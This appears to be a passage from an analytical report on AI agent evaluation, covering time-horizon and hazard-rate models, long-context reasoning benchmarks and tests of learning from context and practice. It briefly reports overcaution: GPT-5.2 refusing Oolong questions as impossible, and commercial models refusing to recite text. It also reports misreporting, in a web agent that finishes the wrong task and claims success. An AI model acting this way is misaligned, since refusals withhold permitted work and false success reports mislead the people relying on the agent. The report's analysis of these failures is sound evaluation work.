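| 44 minutes | 60% | 99.5% | 80% |
| 4.9 hours | 3% | 97% | 50% |
| 24 hours | almost 0% | 85% | 42% |
| 100 hours | almost 0% | 50% | 25% |

The pooled 80% horizon is about 44 minutes and the pooled 50% horizon is about 4.9 hours, a ratio of 0.15. The ratio would be 0.32 for either the easy tasks or the hard tasks alone. The agent fails nearly all the hard tasks once they take more than a few hours, so beyond that point the pooled success rate follows the slow decline on the easy tasks.

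The failure rate on each task stays constant, but the failure rate in this curve falls from about 25% of attempts in the first hour to about 2% of the survivors in the sixth. The curve doesn't describe a typical task, so its decline doesn't mean that the agent becomes more reliable as it works. Demographers see the same effect in death rates. The frailest people tend to die first, so a group's death rate can level off even while each survivor's own risk keeps rising.

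Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his 2025 paper. The figures of one hour and 100 hours are invented, and real tasks won't fall neatly into two groups. But real tasks differ a great deal, as GPT-5's all-or-nothing results on many of METR's tasks showed.

### Agents that repair their errors

A rival explanation is that agents notice and repair their mistakes, and get better at it as a task goes on. To add repair to the step model, let $r$ be the share of errors that the agent fixes before they do lasting harm. Its chance of getting safely past a step rises from $p$ to

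$$p + (1-p)\,r = 1-(1-p)(1-r).$$

If each step succeeds with probability $p = 0.99$ and a fraction $r = 0.9$ of errors are caught and repaired, the effective success rate per step is 0.999. The chance of completing the task then falls to half after 693 steps instead of 69. Repairing nine errors in ten therefore improves reliability as much as making a tenth as many errors. Such repair draws on both long-context reasoning and in-context adaptation.

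If $r$ stays constant, though, repair lengthens the half-life but leaves the ratio of the horizons at 0.32. METR's researchers compared transcripts of failed runs and found that a later model adapted to its mistakes much better than GPT-4 had. This may help explain why horizons have grown, but it doesn't show that an agent's failure rate falls during a task.

For that to happen, the agent must make fewer errors or catch more of them as the work goes on. A programming agent might write tests in its first two hours that later catch bugs it would have missed at the start. But the agent may also become less reliable as the context fills up, losing track of what it has tried and building on errors it never noticed.

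A Weibull curve, the standard next step up from a constant rate, covers both cases:

$$S(t) = 0.5^{(t/T)^k}, \qquad t_{80} \approx 0.32^{1/k}\,T.$$

The failure rate falls as the task goes on if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. At $k = 1$, the curve matches Ord's original model.

In February 2026, Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* dropped the assumption of a constant failure rate. Another researcher had fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found $k$ below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, compared with about 0.37 for human testers. Ord concluded that agents' failure rates fall systematically during a task, and that some important difference between humans and agents remains.

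His conclusion goes further than the evidence. At $k = 0.6$, the 80% horizon is 0.15 of the 50% horizon, almost exactly the ratio in the mixture example, where each task has a constant failure rate. The fits are good evidence against a single constant rate for the whole suite, but differences between tasks could produce the same fits without any improvement in repair.

### What data would tell the explanations apart

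More precise horizon curves would not settle whether an agent's failure rate stays constant, falls or rises within a task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that when the 80% horizon on a METR-style curve is less than a quarter of the 50% horizon, all three patterns can produce the same curve, each with a suitable spread of task difficulty. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon, well below that threshold.

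Comparing repeated runs of shorter tasks with single runs of longer ones can show whether an agent's failure rate changes as it works. If the rate is constant, two runs of a four-hour task carry as much risk of failure as one run of an eight-hour task of the same kind. The share of four-hour tasks on which both runs succeed should then equal the success rate on eight-hour tasks. If the failure rate falls as the agent works, the second half of the eight-hour run carries less risk than the first, and the eight-hour success rate will be higher than that share. If the failure rate rises, the eight-hour success rate will be lower.

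In the mixture example, two runs of the same task at the 4.9-hour horizon both succeed about 47% of the time, because an agent that can do an easy task once can usually do it again. If all tasks were equally hard and the curve bent only because repair improved, both runs would succeed $0.5 \times 0.5$, or 25%, of the time.

Zhao applied this comparison to two public releases of METR's data, with about 41,600 and 24,000 runs. No model in either release showed clear evidence of a failure rate that falls during a task. In the older release, results for all five of the most capable models pointed to a rising rate. Results from the newer release were less clear. Three of the five leading models that could be compared across separate batches of runs showed the same pattern, but none of ten models did when Zhao used only tasks that people had completed under timed conditions.

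These results weaken the case for improving repair, but they depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Repeated runs of a given task must be independent. A server fault that stops several runs at once would violate this, so Zhao also compared runs from different batches. Difficulty must also vary as much among short tasks as among long ones, which may be false if they come from different sources. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao says AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation, though the author checked it. Readers can check the central comparison by hand.

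The time a task takes a human may also be a poor measure of the risk an agent faces. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that METR's tasks hardly get harder for AI as human time rises from two to 30 minutes, but get steadily harder outside that range. An apparent change in the failure rate could therefore come from the tasks, and Zhao accepts this as a possible explanation for the rising rates.

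A better experiment would cut the same task to several lengths and run each version many times. In the arithmetic investigation described earlier, one version might end after the agent rules out the training data, another after it finds the faulty change, and a third after it fixes the model. If the success rate falls more slowly with each added hour of similar work, the agent is becoming more reliable as it works.

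Evaluators could also measure repair directly by planting an error in the agent's work history, such as a note that a crashed run finished normally. The share of planted errors that the agent corrects estimates $r$, and planting them early in some runs and late in others would show whether $r$ changes. Some step-by-step evidence already suggests that $r$ does not rise. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that agents rarely recovered after a first error, though in artificial tasks and mostly with small or older models.

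### What a longer 50% horizon shows

A longer 50% horizon doesn't by itself show that an agent can do long work dependably, and the model with the longer 50% horizon may even be the less dependable of two. When METR altered its data for Opus 4.6 by turning failures on short tasks into successes, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the change could only improve the model's record. The 80% horizon nearly doubled.

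Even an 80% success rate is low for work that nobody checks, and estimates at higher rates depend heavily on the choice of curve. For Opus 4.6, the constant-rate model gives a 99% horizon of about ten minutes. Extending METR's standard curve gives about 20 seconds, which probably reflects the few failures on trivial tasks more than any real limit. Ord calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain", and gives an example in which a Weibull curve makes the horizon a twentieth as long as METR's curve does. METR doesn't report 99% horizons, because measuring them would take many more tasks, and very short ones, but it expects them to grow at a similar pace to horizons at other success rates.

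The choice of curve matters just as much for tasks longer than the 50% horizon. If an agent has a 50% horizon of 12 hours, a constant failure rate gives it about a 1% chance of finishing a project that would take a person 80 working hours. METR's flatter curve for Opus 4.6 gives about 24%. Neither figure has been tested, since the suite had no tasks over 30 hours. The higher chance would be far more useful to a laboratory that can run many copies and recognise the successes.

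The reason for a flat curve also affects what a low 80% horizon means. In the mixture example, the pooled 80% horizon is 44 minutes, but the agent completes 97% of the easy tasks that take almost five hours. A laboratory that learned which tasks were easy could let the agent do those unsupervised. If all tasks of a given length were equally hard for the agent, the laboratory would have to keep checking the agent's work on anything much longer than 44 minutes.

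## Controlled experiments on long-context reasoning

An agent that fails in the tenth hour of a task may have reached a harder step, or it may have lost track of a history that has grown too long. Horizon curves can't separate the two causes, but a simple experiment can. A researcher takes a problem that a model usually solves in a short prompt, adds text that leaves the answer unchanged, and asks again. If $A(L)$ is the model's accuracy on inputs of $L$ tokens and $L_0$ is the original length, the loss from the added text is

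$$\Delta(L) = A(L_0) - A(L).$$

The hard part of these experiments is changing only the length of the input, because added text may also resemble the evidence and mislead the model, push the evidence further from the question, or give the model more items to work through.

### From planted facts to harder retrieval

In the best-known early test, Gregory Kamradt's needle in a haystack (2023), a model had to retrieve a fact hidden in a long run of Paul Graham's essays. Leading models soon did well on such tests, which are easier than they look. The planted sentence stands out from the essays and usually shares words with the question, and the model can ignore everything else. *OOLONG* (Bertsch, Pratapa et al., 2025) notes that a program could pass almost trivially by showing a model one sentence at a time and asking whether it contained the needle. *Can LLMs reason over extended multilingual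 contexts?* (Hengle, Bajpai et al., 2026) says that multilingual versions have the same weakness, because they mainly measure whether a model can locate a buried fact.

Later tests made the evidence harder to find or use. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu and colleagues, 2024) varied the position of the evidence and found that models did worse when it was near the middle of the input. *RULER* (2024) varied the input length and added other tasks, such as tracing a chain of variables or finding the most common words in a long list. *NoLiMa* (2025) removed most of the shared wording between question and evidence, and retrieval got worse. In its study of context rot, the software company Chroma argued for varying only the length and keeping the difficulty constant, because many tests meant to measure the effect of length also make the problem harder.

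Some of these weaknesses were already modest in 2024. Between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, GPT-4o's score fell from 90.4% to 88.2% on one of RULER's question-answering tasks and from 71.2% to 63.2% on another. These figures come from *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025), whose main experiment was designed to find out why accuracy falls even when a model can find everything it needs.

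### Length by itself

Du and colleagues split short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and coding into evidence and a question. They put the evidence at the start of the input, where models find it most easily, and the question at the end, with Paul Graham's essays in between. In a separate run, they asked the model to recite the evidence and question word for word, and counted any difference as a failure. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was still 24.2% lower than with the short versions.

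The essays might have distracted the model, so the researchers replaced them with blank spaces. The losses usually shrank but didn't disappear. In one example, 25,000 spaces separated three small equations from the question. The model calculated that $x_2 = 100$ but three steps later described $x_2$ as unknown.

The distance between the evidence and the question might also have caused the drop. When the researchers put the spaces before the evidence, leaving it next to the question, Llama's accuracy still fell by up to 20% and that of Mistral 7B, another small open model, by up to 17%. In the last version, they kept the original distance but masked the filler so that the model could attend only to the evidence and the question. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of 50 fell from 97% with no filler to 47% with 30,000 masked tokens. The paper links this to a bias, acquired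 in training, that makes models handle some positions in the input worse than others.

This is good evidence that perfect retrieval doesn't guarantee correct reasoning, at least in small models, but the evidence for large commercial models is much weaker. The researchers never ran the recitation check on the commercial models because those models sometimes refused to recite. With blank filler, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 kept a perfect score on the addition task at every length, and Gemini did better on school mathematics with 30,000 spaces than with none.

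The worst result for a commercial model, a fall of almost 68 points for Claude on general-knowledge questions, needs checking before anyone relies on it. The paper gives the same four figures for Claude on the addition task and on coding, which looks like a copying error. The version of Claude named in the text also differs from the one in the table.

### Combining thousands of easy items

A research agent often needs to use most of a long history, so finding one passage is not enough. Bertsch and colleagues built Oolong for this kind of problem. In its synthetic half, the input is a collection of short texts, and the questions are about the whole collection. At 128,000 tokens, the input might contain about 2,100 text messages that are each easy to classify, with questions such as how many are spam or whether spam became more common after a certain date.

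The realistic half uses transcripts of *Critical Role*, a Dungeons & Dragons show whose fans have counted its dice rolls and spells by hand. For example, the model might have to count how many times the players rolled over three episodes, with the rolls scattered through hours of jokes, rules disputes and revised decisions.

For a numerical answer, the score is $0.75^{|y-\hat{y}|}$, where $y$ is the true number and $\hat{y}$ is the model's answer. An answer off by one scores 0.75 and one off by five scores 0.24, so the scores below are not percentages of correct answers.

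| Model | Synthetic, 8K | Synthetic, 32K | Synthetic, 128K | Transcripts, 55K | Transcripts, 175K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 90.9 | 81.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 | 54.1 |
| GPT-5 | 85.6 | 76.1 | 46.4 | 58.7 | 36.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 74.4 | 55.7 | 48.0 | 50.6 | 26.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 61.8 | 47.3 | 23.1 | 45.7 | 25.4 |

Of the models tested, only Gemini 3 Pro scored above 50 on the synthetic half at 128,000 tokens, though nearly all accept at least 200,000.

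A model's usable context is the longest input on which it still performs acceptably, so it depends on the task and the standard. For a minimum score of 80 on the synthetic half, Gemini 3 Pro's usable context was about 32,000 tokens out of an advertised million, and GPT-5's was about 16,000. For a minimum of 60, the figures were 128,000 and 64,000. A vendor's advertised window can be accurate even though no single usable length holds for every task.

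A model that mislabels 1% of 2,100 messages gets about 21 wrong, which could ruin an exact count. To test how much such errors matter, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct label beside every message. Scores rose by 0.8 to 10.9 points, and the gain was no larger on longer inputs, so most of the difficulty lay in picking out the relevant items and combining them.

Some of the lost points had little to do with reasoning, though. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 3 Pro gave no answer to 45% of the synthetic questions because it reached its output limit while still reasoning. At 512,000 tokens, the share fell to 11.8%, and the researchers couldn't explain the improvement.

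GPT-5.2 often refused instead, calling the task impossible or intractable. At 256,000 tokens, it attempted 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, while GPT-5 attempted 83% and got 44.5% of those right. GPT-5.2 therefore answered about 17% of all questions correctly, and GPT-5 about 37%. These results don't show which model was better at combining information, because GPT-5.2 may have attempted easier questions and its total includes the questions it didn't attempt. To measure what such a model can do, an evaluator would have to get it to attempt more of the questions.

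### Web agents with a long history

In all these experiments, the model answers a question about text, but a web agent has to take actions, each of which can move it further from its goal. *Evaluating Long-Context Reasoning in LLM-Based WebAgents* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents could resume a task after a long interruption.

The researchers started with a public collection of 543 tasks on live websites, kept 56 that Claude 3.5 or 3.7 had completed, and split each in two. For example, the agent might first be asked to find hotels near an airport, and later to find restaurants near "that airport". Between the two halves, the researchers inserted records of unrelated browsing to bring the history to between 25,000 and 150,000 tokens. They also moved the agent to the last page of the last unrelated task. To succeed, it had to remember which airport the user meant, return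 to the right website and pass every checkpoint there.

According to the paper's summary, success fell from 40–50% with no interruption to under 10% in long contexts, but the four models differed more than this suggests. GPT-4.1's success rate fell from 44.4% to 2.7% at 150,000 tokens, while that of o4-mini, a reasoning model, fell from 46.2% to 21.2%. Averaged over the lengths tested, Claude 3.7 succeeded 25.1% of the time and Llama 4 Maverick 17.1%, although the researchers tested Llama only up to 75,000 tokens.

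Agents often repeated a useless action until they ran out of steps, even though their instructions included advice on escaping loops. Others completed the wrong task. One agent retained the instruction to look for cruises on a particular company's site but lost the user's route, Miami to the Bahamas, and stopped after a general search. In the most extreme case, an agent finished the last unrelated task and reported success.

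*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of agent failures, cites the study by Chung and colleagues as showing that agents lost track of their goal rather than failing at retrieval. That distinction is hard to maintain given the study's counts. GPT-4.1 never got back to the right website in 72% of its runs. Chung and colleagues count these runs as retrieval failures, but the agent had usually carried on with the unrelated task, so the two kinds of failure largely overlap here.

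After the interruption, the o4-mini agent returned to the right site in 59% of runs and completed the task in 37% of those, not far below its 46% with no interruption. GPT-4.1 returned in 28% of runs and completed the task in a quarter of those. Tasks with a memorable website may also be easier to finish, so these shares are only a rough guide to how much of the loss came from the interruption.

The experiment doesn't isolate length as well as the masking test did. The inserted sessions compete with the real task, and the agent also starts on the wrong page, which doesn't happen in the uninterrupted version. Accuracy dropped sharply as soon as the researchers inserted any sessions, which would fit confusion about which task is current at least as well as a history that is too long. Live websites also add noise, since a page can change or block the agent between runs. Still, a person who returns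 to a project after a week of other work faces much the same problem, and so would a research agent.

### Where the models of 2026 stand

Developers now report long-context ability mainly through MRCR (multi-round coreference resolution). The test gives a model a long artificial conversation in which a user makes several nearly identical requests, such as for poems on the same subject. The model must then reproduce the answer to one of them, for example the fifth. The hardest standard version has eight such answers, and the surrounding text is similar, so they don't stand out the way a sentence planted in unrelated text does.

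| Model | 256K–512K tokens | Up to or at 1M tokens | Who measured it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | – | 18.5% | Anthropic |
| Gemini 3 Pro | – | 26.3% | Google |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | – | 76% | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | – | 32.2% | Unclear |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 74.0% | OpenAI |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 96.3% | OpenAI |

The figures for Sol and Astra come from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and those for the two older Claude models come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*. The trade magazine R&D World quotes Google's score for Gemini 3 Pro. The figures for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 come second-hand from a blog, CodingFleet, which also attributes Google's 26.3% score to a different Gemini model.

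The table isn't suitable for ranking companies. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) warns that MRCR scores from different sources aren't comparable, partly because OpenAI uses a very high reasoning setting for its own scores. OpenAI's launch figures for Astra are the best results at any effort level. Context Arena, an independent site that runs models in a uniform set-up, would be better for comparing companies.

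Sol and Astra are safer to compare because one company ran both on the same test. Sol lost almost 18 points between the two length bands, while Astra lost less than four. If OpenAI's figures are accurate, the best models no longer have serious difficulty finding the right one of eight similar passages in a million tokens. OpenAI has already replaced Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, so these figures may understate current ability.

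Progress has not been steady, however. allthings.how's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card* reports that Claude Opus 4.7 improved on its predecessor, Opus 4.6, in software engineering but got worse at retrieving several items from a long context. An evaluator can't assume that a new model has kept its predecessor's long-context ability just because it is better at other things.

MRCR also still tests finding and counting. GPT-5.2 did very well on it but poorly on Oolong, though the poor result was partly due to refusals to answer.

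GraphWalks is a more demanding test. It gives the model a list of links between nodes with meaningless names and sets one of two tasks: find the nodes reached by following links outwards from a starting point, or find all the nodes that link to a given one. At a million tokens, CodingFleet lists GPT-5.5 at 45.4% on the first task and 58.5% on the second. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 40% and 72.0%. Both models could retrieve about three-quarters of the MRCR passages at that length. But a longer GraphWalks input is also a bigger graph with more to trace, so Chroma objects that the test can't show whether a model failed because of the length or the extra work.

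Two tests from early 2026 put the long input inside an agent's task. *LOCA-bench* (2026) keeps the task the same but enlarges the environment, so the agent's tools return more material. Most models, including leading ones, did sharply worse as the context grew, and the gaps between models widened. A larger environment may also take more steps to explore, and experiments on agents have to address this confound separately.

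*AgentLongBench* (2026) also found that performance fell sharply in longer episodes, but concluded that length alone didn't explain the drop. Models struggled to track facts that changed repeatedly over many steps. They also did worse when the answer was in dense tool output, even at the same total length. This is compatible with the masking experiment, because length can cause some of the drop without causing most of it. A research log is full of changing facts and dense output, so its length in tokens is probably a poor guide to how hard it will be for an agent.

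Models have largely stopped missing a single planted fact or confusing a few similar passages. Models from late 2025 still failed to combine thousands of simple items, and models from the first half of 2026 still often failed on large graphs. It is less certain whether Astra and its successors have the same weaknesses. OpenAI's launch table for Astra lists only MRCR, a retrieval test, under long context, and a model can retrieve almost perfectly with or without these weaknesses.

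### What a harness can recover

In most of these experiments, a model reads one very long input by itself. An agent can often avoid that. With a code tool, it could solve a GraphWalks problem exactly by writing a short program, or classify Oolong's text messages one at a time and count them with a program. Low scores on such tests are evidence about the model, but they may greatly understate what an agent built on it can do.

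A simple change in prompting can recover much of the accuracy lost on long inputs. Du and colleagues had Mistral recite the evidence from the long input, then solve the problem in a fresh prompt that contained only the recitation. On school mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of filler, its accuracy rose from 35.5% to 66.7%, close to its 70.6% on the short version. The method depends on identifying the relevant evidence, which was easy here because it was all in one block.

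Chung and colleagues tried something similar with web agents. Before each action, a separate prompt asked the model to summarise whatever in the history mattered to the current task. Success at 150,000 tokens improved modestly for three of the models. In a few cases, though, the agent carried on with the wrong task despite a relevant summary. In *LOCA-bench*, clearing old tool output, giving the agent a memory and letting it call tools from code worked better, often reducing the loss and sometimes raising overall success.

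Context handling can also make results worse. On the Dungeons & Dragons transcripts, Bertsch and colleagues gave GPT-5 a search tool and a code tool for up to five steps instead of the full text. It scored 16 to 18 points lower than when it read everything. The search tool matched words, and a conversation in which players revise earlier events is hard to search that way. A better harness might well close the gap, but the result shows that an agent can do worse than its model does alone.

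Researchers often learn only later which entries mattered, as with the crashed run in the arithmetic example. The artificial inputs leave out this difficulty. In almost every fixed-task experiment, the experimenter decides beforehand which text is relevant, and the question indicates roughly what to look for.

OpenAI has added a feature to Codex, its coding agent, that lets Astra keep notes from one context window to the next and search earlier windows for test results the notes left out. Astra would still need a sign that its notes might be unreliable before it searched.

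## Controlled experiments on adaptation from context

In the experiments on length, researchers added text that should have left the model's answer unchanged. To test adaptation, they add something that should change it, such as a rulebook, a set of measurements or several rounds of practice at a game. If $A_0$ is the model's score without this material and $A_1$ its score with it, the gain from adaptation is

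$$G = A_1 - A_0.$$

A high $A_1$ alone is weak evidence of adaptation, because the model may have seen the same facts or the same game in training. Researchers therefore look for material that can't have been in the training data, such as the laws of an invented country, which should keep $A_0$ near zero. When they can't be sure that $A_0$ is near zero, they have to measure it by running the same model without the rulebook or the practice.

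### Learning from a document

Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), at Tencent and Fudan University, built CL-bench from invented and obscure material. It has 500 contexts, each a document or set of documents, and 1,899 tasks that depend on them. The input averages about 10,000 tokens, which is short by current standards.

| Category | What the context supplies | Example of a task | Average of ten models | Best model |
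|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge reasoning | Specialised knowledge, such as the law of a fictional country | Decide a legal case | 18% | 25.3% |
| Rule system application | The rules of a new game, programming language or branch of mathematics | Analyse a position in the game | 17% | 23.7% |
| Procedural task execution | Manuals and workflows | Find the fault in a product | 19% | 23.8% |
| Empirical discovery and simulation | Experimental data, observations or a simulated environment | Analyse how electrons spiral in a magnetic field | 12% | 18.1% |

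Subject experts wrote the contexts in CL-bench by inventing content, altering real facts, or choosing material too recent or obscure for models to know well. They spent about 20 hours on each context and its tasks. About half the tasks come in sequences within one conversation, where later tasks depend on the solutions to earlier ones. A model given the tasks without the contexts solved fewer than 1% of them, so nearly all of a model's score counts as gain from the context.

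The experts also wrote an average of 16.6 yes-or-no questions for grading each task. GPT-5.1 graded the answers, and a task counted as solved only if its answer passed every question.

| Model | Tasks solved | Failures that ignored the context | Failures that misused it | Failures with format errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 23.7% | 55% | 62% | 35% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 21.1% | 56% | 66% | 40% |
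| GPT-5.2 | 18.1% | 59% | 65% | 34% |
| o3 | 17.8% | 60% | 65% | 33% |
| Kimi K2 | 17.6% | 59% | 66% | 36% |
| HY 2.0 | 17.2% | 60% | 66% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.8% | 56% | 66% | 34% |
| Qwen 3 Max | 14.1% | 65% | 64% | 40% |
| Doubao 1.6 | 13.4% | 66% | 63% | 46% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13.2% | 66% | 60% | 38% |

The error columns add up to more than 100% because one answer can fail in several ways. Better models ignored the context less often, but they misused it about as often as the weaker ones. In one task, the context was the manual for a drone delivery system, and the user demanded a function that would skip the safety checks. Gemini 3 Pro correctly replied that no such function existed, but its alternative plan left out the required airspace request and didn't specify which drone should fly where.

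The all-or-nothing rule may make the answers look worse than they were. Suppose a model meets each requirement with probability 0.9, independently of the others. It would then solve a task with 16.6 requirements about 17% of the time ($0.9^{16.6}$), which matches the ten models' average. Real requirements aren't independent, so this doesn't show that the models met 90% of them, but a score of 17% is compatible with mostly correct answers. The format errors also suggest that some failures had more to do with following instructions than with learning.

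The grader adds some uncertainty. Human annotators agreed with it on more than 90% of a sample of 100 answers. If that figure refers to whole tasks, it is less reassuring than it sounds, because a grader that failed every answer would be right about 83% of the time.

The last category, in which the model has to find a pattern that nobody has written down, is the most relevant to automated research. Dou and colleagues conclude that models are worse at this than at applying rules they have read, but the results by task type support that less clearly. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data, well above its overall score. Records of observations (16.8%) and simulated environments, where most models scored below 11%, lowered the category's average. Without a human baseline, nobody knows how much of this reflects the difficulty of the tasks.

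Input length also affects scores on CL-bench. Claude Opus 4.5 scored more than 20 points lower on inputs of over 120,000 tokens than on those of under 15,000. However, the paper's own summary gives 65,000 tokens as the longest input. A low score can therefore reflect both a failure to learn and the problems with long inputs described in the previous section.

Later scores are scarce. In December 2026, the price-comparison site AnotherWrapper listed Tencent's Hy3 at 23.8%, but the site ranked only three models and the figure is unconfirmed. On *CLBench-V*, a separate benchmark that adds images, the best overall score among six models was 0.28. Neither result shows how GPT-6 Astra or the newest Claude models would do.

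### Learning by acting

CL-bench gives the model all the information it needs, but in the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 the agent has to find it out by playing. Each game appears as a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones in harder puzzles, so an agent that passed the first level by luck will probably get stuck.

Of the 135 games, 25 are public, 55 are for tests run by the organisers, and 55 are for a competition, according to *Schema* (2026). Keeping most of them unpublished makes it much harder for a developer to train on the games themselves.

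The score rewards quick learning. If first-time human players needed $h$ actions to finish a level and the agent needs $a$, its score for that level, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explained at launch, is

$$s = \min\left(1, \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2\right).$$

An agent that takes twice as many actions as people did scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. An unfinished level scores zero, and later levels count for more. An agent could finish every level and still score 0.5% if it took 14 times as many actions as people did, so the score isn't the share of games solved. ARC Prize found that leading models tend either to fail to work out a game or to play it about as efficiently as people do, so very low scores mostly reflect games the model never worked out.

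The human figures come from a study of 486 members of the public. *VISTA* (2026) reports that a game qualified only if at least two of them independently completed all its levels. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and does not describe the typical person. OpenAI estimates from the official logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

At launch, $h$ was the count for the second-best of ten players. ARC Prize now describes it as the median among players who finished the level, which is easier to match. The change may explain why Claude Opus 4.6's launch score appears as 0.25% in early reports and 0.50% in later ones, but it is far too small to explain the results that followed.

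| Model | Score on the organisers' games | When |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | March 2026 launch |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | Spring 2026 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | July 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | July 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | September 2026 |

The first and last figures are in Buntz (2026), *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. The GPT-5.5 result comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and the Opus 5 result from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5*.

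Some of the rise may come from practice with this kind of puzzle. Opus 5 was the first leading Claude model for which Anthropic could have studied the format before finishing development, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* suggests that Anthropic may have trained it on similar puzzles. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved on its predecessor by much less than it did on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of one conventional puzzle before making a move, but did worse than the older Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

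ARC Prize credits the Opus 5 result to better logical reasoning, and no one can tell from Witness what was in the training data. Still, keeping games unpublished only prevents a model from memorising those particular games. A model that has practised thousands of similar ones starts with a good idea of what to try, so its $A_0$ is no longer near zero.

### Where the ability resides

Astra's results at each reasoning setting depend heavily on whether it has only its own notes, as in the Standard harness, or also keeps its earlier reasoning.

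| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the Standard harness, raising the setting from low to maximum adds 45 points, probably because the model has to work out again whatever its notes omit, and more reasoning helps. This doesn't explain why it did better at "none" than at "low". In the Provider Adapter harness, the model keeps what it has worked out, and the setting hardly matters. When the model solved a game in both harnesses at the same setting, it used 49% fewer tokens in the Provider Adapter harness, which also suggests that it was repeating less work.

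The Provider Adapter harness contains no hints about the games, so the model must infer the rules itself. The harness determines how much of what the model inferred is still available at the next move. Context handling cannot explain the whole improvement between models. With retained reasoning and compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 38.3% on the public games, and Astra beat Sol by 55 points when both used the standard harness.

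If people build their knowledge of a game into a harness, a model's high score can come from the harness rather than the model's own ability. The Decoder reported that in a test with Duke University, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a handmade harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. An evaluator who saw only the first score would have credited the model with what the programmers had learned.

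Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims that Opus 5 reached 99.95% with its software. This result is harder to classify. If a general-purpose harness really raised the model's score from 30% to nearly 100%, then Opus 5 could already learn such games in July, and the official test did not show it. But the vendor reported the score itself and has an interest in it, so the claim needs to be tested with an independent run on unpublished games.

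Even the Standard harness may not compare models fairly, because a neutral interface can suit one company's models better than another's. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether the official runs of Sol used an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's already had. If they did, part of Opus 5's lead over Sol in July came from the interface.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

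Adaptation also matters in ordinary conversation, where users rarely state everything they want at the start. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and colleagues split complete instructions for tasks such as writing code into pieces, which a simulated user revealed one per turn. Across six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average than when the full instruction was given at once. When the model received all the pieces in one message, it did almost as well as with the original instruction, so the splitting itself did little harm.

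By the last turn, the model had the same information in both cases. The difference was that it had usually attempted an answer too early, guessed the missing details, and kept its guesses even when the user contradicted them. Most of the loss came from inconsistency between runs, and the best runs declined much less. The models date from early 2025, so the size of the effect may be out of date. Guessing early and keeping the guess would be a serious problem for a research agent, whose early hypotheses are often wrong.

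### Practice over many attempts

During a two-week project, an agent needs to improve by learning from its earlier work. In *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), the research institute Epoch AI tested this with *Earthborne Rangers*, an obscure card game about exploring a wilderness. The opening section has 21 objectives and takes an experienced player two to four hours. The agent plays it 10 or 30 times, keeps notes, and is told that only the last playthroughs count.

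In July 2026, models' scores stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives an expert had achieved. Newer models scored somewhat higher than those of a year before, but only because they started higher, so someone comparing only final scores would have wrongly concluded that models had become better at learning.

The records show two reasons. First, players lose cards through "fatigue", which shortens each day in the game, and the models didn't learn to lose fewer. Random play loses 3.5 cards a round and expert play about 0.6, while GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both lost 2.1. Second, the agents explored too little. The choice of starting deck can double the best achievable score, and the agents could use most of their playthroughs to experiment, but they kept returning to the same few decks.

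Epoch AI later added a more direct measure. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page defines the learning score as

$$G = \text{best of playthroughs 9 and 10} - \text{best of 2 without practice}.$$

The second term comes from a separate run in which the agent has only two playthroughs and knows that both count. Because both terms use the better of two attempts, luck raises them about equally. Around the July launch, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained an average of five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models had gained two or three. These averages are based on as few as five runs per model, but the change is large enough to overturn the launch report's conclusion for the newest models.

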